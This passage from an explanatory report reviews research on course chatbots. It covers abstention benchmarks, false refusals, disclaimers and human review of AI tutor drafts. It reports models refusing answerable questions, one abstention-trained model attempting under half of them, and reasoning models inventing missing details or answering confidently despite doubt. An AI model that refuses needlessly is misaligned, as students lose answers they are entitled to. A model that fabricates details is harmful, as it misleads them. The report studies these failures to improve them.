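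Weak judges may also have trouble recognising false refusals. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 judges pairs of conversations based on a document. One conversation in each pair contained a single flaw, and the judge had to find it and choose its type from a list of seven. The weakest judges chose "unnecessary refusal" about 18 percentage points less often than they should have and greatly overused "evasion". They often detected that a reply was unhelpful but missed that the document contained the answer. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was within two percentage points of the correct share for every type of flaw.

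An instructor can avoid most of these problems in a 100-question test by reading the replies. Automatic judging becomes worthwhile when someone wants to repeat the test after every change to the model, the prompt or the documents.

### What the large tests have found

Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models from 2025 and earlier. They made questions unanswerable in six ways, including removing a fact, adding a contradiction or introducing a false premise. The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% when the model had one document and 47.4% when it had several.

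A refusal counted as accurate only if it also gave the right reason, such as missing information or a contradiction, so the 47.4% doesn't mean that the model answered more than half of the questions it should have refused. With one document, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the time, but its reason was right in just 54.1% of cases, and it refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. For a course chatbot, the reason matters when the student needs to act on it. For example, a student who is told that the syllabus gives two different dates can forward that message to the instructor.

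AbstentionBench combines 20 sets of questions and includes more than 35,000 unanswerable ones, such as questions with no known answer, false premises, outdated information or missing details. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They sometimes invented the missing details, or expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

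These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the finding about reasoning only partly holds for newer ones. Thakur and colleagues compared 13 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Without documents, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight of them and increased it in none. With retrieved documents, the effect varied by model. The result also changed when they counted denying a question's premise as abstaining, so part of the apparent harm depends on the scoring rule.

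The Minecraft test is closer to a course chatbot because its models searched documents before answering. These are some of the results with one search per question.

| Model | Unanswerable accuracy | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 87.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 83.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 13.0% | 0.6% |

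Gemma 4 31B nearly matched the most cautious model on unanswerable questions while wrongly refusing only about a fifth as many answerable ones, so abstaining more when there is no answer doesn't always mean many more false refusals. Qwen3-Next scored low partly because denying a question's premise doesn't count toward the score. Averaged over all models and settings, search raised accuracy on unanswerable questions from 17.1% to 56.4%. Allowing up to two further searches lowered that accuracy to 46.4% and improved accuracy on answerable questions by less than one percentage point.

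Training a model to abstain can raise its accuracy on unanswerable questions but also make it decline many answerable ones. One small model trained this way scored 89.3% on unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

The newest models have been tested in settings less like that of a course chatbot. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, with "I abstain from answering" as one of the options. They asked each model every question three times with the correct answer among the options and three times with a wrong answer in its place.

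| Model | Abstained, correct answer available | Abstained, correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

ChatGPT Astra abstained most of the time whether or not the correct answer was among the options, so the last column alone doesn't show that it was good at noticing when no option was right. Across the eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by only about five percentage points. The models had no documents to consult, so the test measures how cautious they are about difficult facts, not how well they would notice a gap in a syllabus.

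*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) comes closer because its questions depend on supplied data. On 18 scientific tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 could choose an option stating that the data were insufficient, and it never did so when the data were complete. When the researchers withdrew the data, it chose that option 59% of the time but still gave the original answer 37% of the time. Without the option, it gave the original answer 85% of the time. A course chatbot should also have an explicit way to decline, and an instructor can test whether the chatbot uses it by deleting a deadline and asking for it.

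## Do warnings and human review catch the errors that remain?

Even a course chatbot with a good search, an entailment check and a sensible threshold for declining to answer will sometimes show a student a wrong answer. The builder can warn students that this happens, or have a person read each answer before the student sees it.

### A disclaimer in every reply

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a warning in a Canadian university's database course in March and April 2024. The 199 participants first answered a question about database locking on their own, then could revise their answer with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For about half, the tutor ended every reply with a warning, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

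The experiment's 3-by-2 design also varied what students read before they began: the tutor's full instructions, a short summary of its goals or an unrelated text.

The question turned out to be hard for GPT-4. Students could tick several of five options, one of which was "None of these", and the tutor often misled them when they asked whether a particular option was correct. After using it, students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in their answers rose by an average of 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers hadn't planned for the tutor to mislead students, but its errors let them measure how far students followed bad advice.

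| | With disclaimer | Without disclaimer | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in mark | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Options changed | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.19 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26.0 | 22.0 | 0.03 |

Bo and colleagues conclude that disclaimers made students less susceptible to wrong advice, but the evidence is weak. The difference favored disclaimers by 0.09 marks, with about 100 students in each group and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.18.

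It is also unclear whether students became better at telling good advice from bad or just followed less of it. Following less advice would have lowered their marks on questions the tutor could answer well. If the disclaimer had only made students change fewer options, their average loss would have shrunk from 0.14 to about 0.12. It shrank to 0.05, which is weak evidence of better judgement, but neither difference is statistically significant.

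Reading the tutor's full instructions didn't protect students' marks, though their confidence rose less than that of students who read the unrelated text. Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as an easy measure but warn that the effect may wear off. Their comparison of marks covers a single question, so it can't show whether the effect fades when students read the same disclaimer repeatedly.

Many students wanted the tutor to be reliable, or at least to cite course material so they could check its answers. One wanted a guarantee that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me". A disclaimer may not protect the institution either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the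 airline's website.

### Constant doubt and shorter replies

In an earlier experiment by Li's group, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. The group's later quasi-experimental study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested two changes to the chatbot's style. One version expressed uncertainty in every reply, and another gave shorter replies.

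Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always sounded unsure, but the effects on learning were mixed. One likely reason is that learners who stop relying on a chatbot also lose its correct explanations. Li and colleagues conclude that chatbots need to express uncertainty more credibly, and that learners need support to keep working on the material when they give up on the chatbot.

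Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but didn't lead them to consult other resources more often. A careful reader can spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from the sentence before it, and that is easier in a short reply. But a false definition may look consistent with the rest of the reply, so the learner has to open the textbook to find the mistake.

A warning can also change students' behaviour without making them check anything. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, gave 252 school students one of two versions of a maths tutoring program, which behaved identically except that one included a message that the system might make mistakes. Students who saw the message requested significantly more hints. The hints came from the same program, so the increase isn't evidence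 that students verified its answers.

### Which answer should the student doubt?

A warning on every answer can lower a student's trust in the chatbot as a whole, but it gives the student no help in deciding which answer to doubt. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of an error after a warning = odds before × (share of wrong answers with a warning / share of right answers with a warning)

Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 have a warning, it appears on every wrong answer and every correct one, so it doesn't help a student tell them apart. An answer with a warning still has a 10% chance of being wrong. The first warning is useful to a student who thought the chatbot was never wrong, but repeating it doesn't help further.

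Now suppose the software warns only about answers that the earlier example filter would flag, which are 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The ratio of those two rates is 8, which raises the odds of error to 80 to 90, so an answer with a warning is wrong 47% of the time.

This matters because checking takes effort. If each check takes two minutes and always shows whether the answer is right, a student who follows the constant warning and checks every answer will spend 200 minutes finding ten errors. One who checks only the 17 answers with a selective warning will find eight errors in 34 minutes. Jill Watson's low-confidence label is a selective warning. But students may trust answers without a warning more, including, in this example, the two wrong ones that the software missed.

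The wider evidence also favours specific warnings over general ones. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed studies of how people use AI advice and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Citations and noticeable inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, probably because citations make answers easier to check and inconsistencies make errors easier to see. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

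Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and helped people detect errors in three domains. An instructor could write one from the chatbot's test results, such as "This tutor often misreads circuit diagrams." But none of the studies compared different kinds of content, so they don't show whether students would check a deadline more carefully than a definition.

### Tutors who approve every message

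In human review, someone who knows the subject checks the AI's answers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial in which Google and the maths platform Eedi had tutors review every message from LearnLM before sending it. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British schools.

Some students received only pre-written hints when they made a mistake. For the other students, the platform randomly assigned each tutoring session either to a human tutor or to LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, gave both kinds of session. In supervised sessions, they approved LearnLM's drafts if they would have been happy to send them themselves, and edited or replaced the others.

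Tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% including those with edits of only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The most common reason for an edit was pace (44.3% of edits), typically because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had found the answer. Another 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone.

The researchers report five factual errors, or 0.1% of the drafts. Besides the mistake about the highest common factor, LearnLM misreported a student's choice as "Certain" when it was "Impossible", and once put Chinese characters in an English sentence.

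Five is a minimum, however, because the tutors found these errors after the trial when they reviewed the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten. The count would miss any error in the 2,691 drafts they had approved unchanged. If 1% of those contained an unnoticed error, the total would be about 32, or 0.9% of all drafts. The result also depends on what counts as an error. The tutors made about a third of their edits, roughly 310, to improve factual or contextual clarity, but the researchers classed only five drafts as wrong.

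LearnLM also had an easier task than most course chatbots. Its prompt contained the multiple-choice question, the student's wrong answer, and explanations of the correct answer and the likely misconception. A student who asks a course chatbot an open question supplies none of this, so the trial's error rate is a poor guide to how often such a chatbot would make errors.

Students did at least as well with supervised LearnLM as with a human tutor. The percentages below are estimates adjusted for students' earlier performance.

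| Support after a mistake | Right on second attempt | Right on first question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with human review | 93.0% | 66.2% |

On the next topic, LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM did better, so an advantage is likely but not established. Some tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these in their own sessions, the measured difference would be too small.

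No students received LearnLM's messages without review, so we can't tell from the trial how much the review contributed. The tutors' edits for pace and tone may have mattered more to students than the five corrections.

### Drafts for a course forum

Live review requires a tutor to be on call while students work, but students on a discussion forum already expect to wait for a reply. Qiao, Denny and Giacaman (2025), in *Oversight in Action*, describe AIDA, a tool that drafts forum replies for an instructor. They used it for the first six weeks of a programming course with 307 students at the University of Auckland.

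The instructor types a command under a student's post, which AIDA hides from the class. AIDA can search the course material and the previous year's forum for relevant passages, and the instructor chooses which to include. GPT-4 then writes a draft, which the instructor edits and releases.

The instructor used AIDA for 95 of the 253 posts in the study. More than half of the drafts needed fewer than ten edits, and most edits were deletions. One student asked about a single detail of an assignment, and GPT-4 produced a long answer with sample code. The instructor cut the code and kept the clarification.

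The number of edits is a poor measure of accuracy. The instructor sometimes requested a draft just to get an anonymous reply and then replaced the text, so a heavily edited draft wasn't necessarily bad. A lightly edited draft could also contain an error that the instructor missed. Qiao and colleagues didn't have anyone else check the released answers.

About three quarters of the drafting commands used the option to post anonymously, which made the reply look like another student's. The instructor hoped this would encourage students to help one another. Students knew that the forum had an AI module but couldn't tell which replies came from it, so they had no reason to check those replies more carefully.

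In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) tested drafts before using them with a class. An expert wrote reference answers to 170 questions that students had asked in a Python course in 2023–24. An LLM judge then scored other answers from 0 to 5 by how well they covered the main teaching points of the reference answers.

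One student, for example, wrote `math.radians(x1)` to convert an angle but didn't store the result. The reference answer explains that the student must assign the result to a variable, so a good answer has to make that point.

The course's educators averaged 2.925, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.335. In a run with minimal reasoning, 82% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers scored at least 3, compared with 65% of the educators'. Gemma 27B, an older open model, did worse than the educators, averaging 1.82.

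These scores don't show that the models made fewer false statements, because an answer could cover every teaching point and still add something untrue. The educators answered under time pressure, and a short reply can solve a student's problem without covering everything in the reference. The judge is also imprecise. On a separate set of 100 answers, it gave the same score as an expert 55% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time. The educators' average covers only the 134 questions they answered, while the models answered all 170.

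Van Mullem and colleagues recommend that teachers review the drafts. Teachers on their learning platform, Dodona, now do this with drafts from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers have not yet measured how review affects the accuracy of the answers or how quickly students receive them.

### Do reviewers notice the mistakes?

When a reviewer approves nearly every draft, the drafts may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading closely. In the Eedi trial, tutors reviewed an average of about 213 drafts each, and the five known errors amounted to one in every 723 drafts. Most tutors would therefore never have seen one, and it is hard to stay alert for errors this rare.

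In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how AI advice affects experienced reviewers. They asked 47 trained tutors to judge whether examples of praise for a student were effective, sometimes with a verdict from GPT-4. GPT-4's verdict was wrong on four examples in each set of 20. The paper doesn't give the tutors' error rates on the other 16, but they can be calculated from its averages.

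| | Errors where GPT-4 was wrong | Errors where GPT-4 was right | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors alone | 51.6% | about 25% | 30.4% |
| Tutors shown GPT-4's verdict | 66.0% | about 21% | 29.7% |

If the tutors had accepted every GPT-4 verdict, their error rate would have been 100% in the first column, zero in the second and only 20% overall. They did use their own judgement, but they followed many of the wrong verdicts and overrode about a fifth of the right ones. As a result, they introduced roughly as many errors as they corrected.

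Adding written explanations to GPT-4's verdicts didn't solve the problem. Tutors who saw both made errors on 75% of the examples GPT-4 had got wrong, and took about 10 seconds per example, up from 6 with the verdict alone.

What counts as effective praise is partly a matter of opinion, so these figures probably overstate the difficulty of checking facts. An instructor can check a deadline against the syllabus, and a link to the right page in the draft makes this quick. Finding a subtle error in a long explanation is closer to Chen's task. An instructor can measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting known errors among the drafts and blocking them from reaching students.

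### What review costs

Reviewing a draft can take almost as long as writing a reply. After the Eedi trial, the researchers ran an informal simulation in which six tutors handled chats while six others played students. With LearnLM's drafts, the average session lasted 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, but each tutor could handle 3.5 sessions at once instead of 2.3. That works out at about 41 sessions an hour per tutor instead of 35, a 16% increase.

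The estimated cost per session fell from £1.00 to £0.86, of which LearnLM accounted for less than half a penny. A school that has tutors approve every message therefore still pays nearly the full price of human tutoring.

Students in the Python course asked 1,140 forum questions in one semester. Van Mullem and colleagues calculate that Gemini 3 Flash could have drafted answers to all of them for $5.67. At two minutes per draft, an instructor would need 38 hours to review them.

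Whether drafts save time depends on the question. The Auckland instructor found AIDA helpful for general programming questions and for details buried in assignment handouts. For a brief answer, writing the reply directly was sometimes quicker, and finding the right passages for a very specific question was cumbersome.

Neither forum study reports how long students waited. Even a short delay can matter to a student who is stuck the night before a deadline and could get an unreviewed answer from another chatbot in seconds. One compromise is to immediately send answers that pass the automatic checks and hold only the flagged ones for review. With the example filter, out of every 100 drafts, an instructor would read 17, but two wrong answers would still reach students unreviewed.

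### Reviewing before students ask

Review doesn't delay students if it happens before they need the material. CourseChat uses this approach for practice quizzes. In early demonstrations, Shapiro and Lindemann found that writing multiple-choice questions during a chat wasn't reliable enough, so they prepared 435 questions for 65 course modules. Each question has a stored answer, hint, explanation and excerpt from the course material.

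During a quiz, ordinary software compares the student's choice with the stored answer. The language model generates nothing, so it can't introduce a new error. CourseChat's computers typically respond in about five milliseconds. The researchers tested all 435 questions, including deliberately wrong answers in the tests, and confirmed that each question matched its current source excerpt.

Those tests show that the quiz works consistently, but they don't show that its answers are right. A question can match its source and still have two defensible answers or a mistake in its key. If the key to a net present value question listed $109 instead of $91, CourseChat would mark every student who calculated correctly as wrong. Instructors had not yet approved any of the question banks when Shapiro and Lindemann described them, so preparing questions in advance had not yet delivered its main benefit.

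At three minutes per question, one or more instructors could review all 435 questions in about 22 hours in total, however many students then used them. Shapiro and Lindemann propose a screen that shows each question with its answer, hint, explanation and source excerpt, so that the instructor can edit it, approve it or send it back. When the source changes, someone has to review the affected questions again.

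A prepared bank also has only six or seven questions per module and can't respond to a student's particular confusion, which is why CourseChat keeps its live conversation mode. But some questions students ask in conversation are predictable. CourseChat already uses stored entries for certain policy questions instead of searching the course material. An instructor could similarly write and approve answers to the most common questions about deadlines and late work, and would need to recheck them only when the rules changed.
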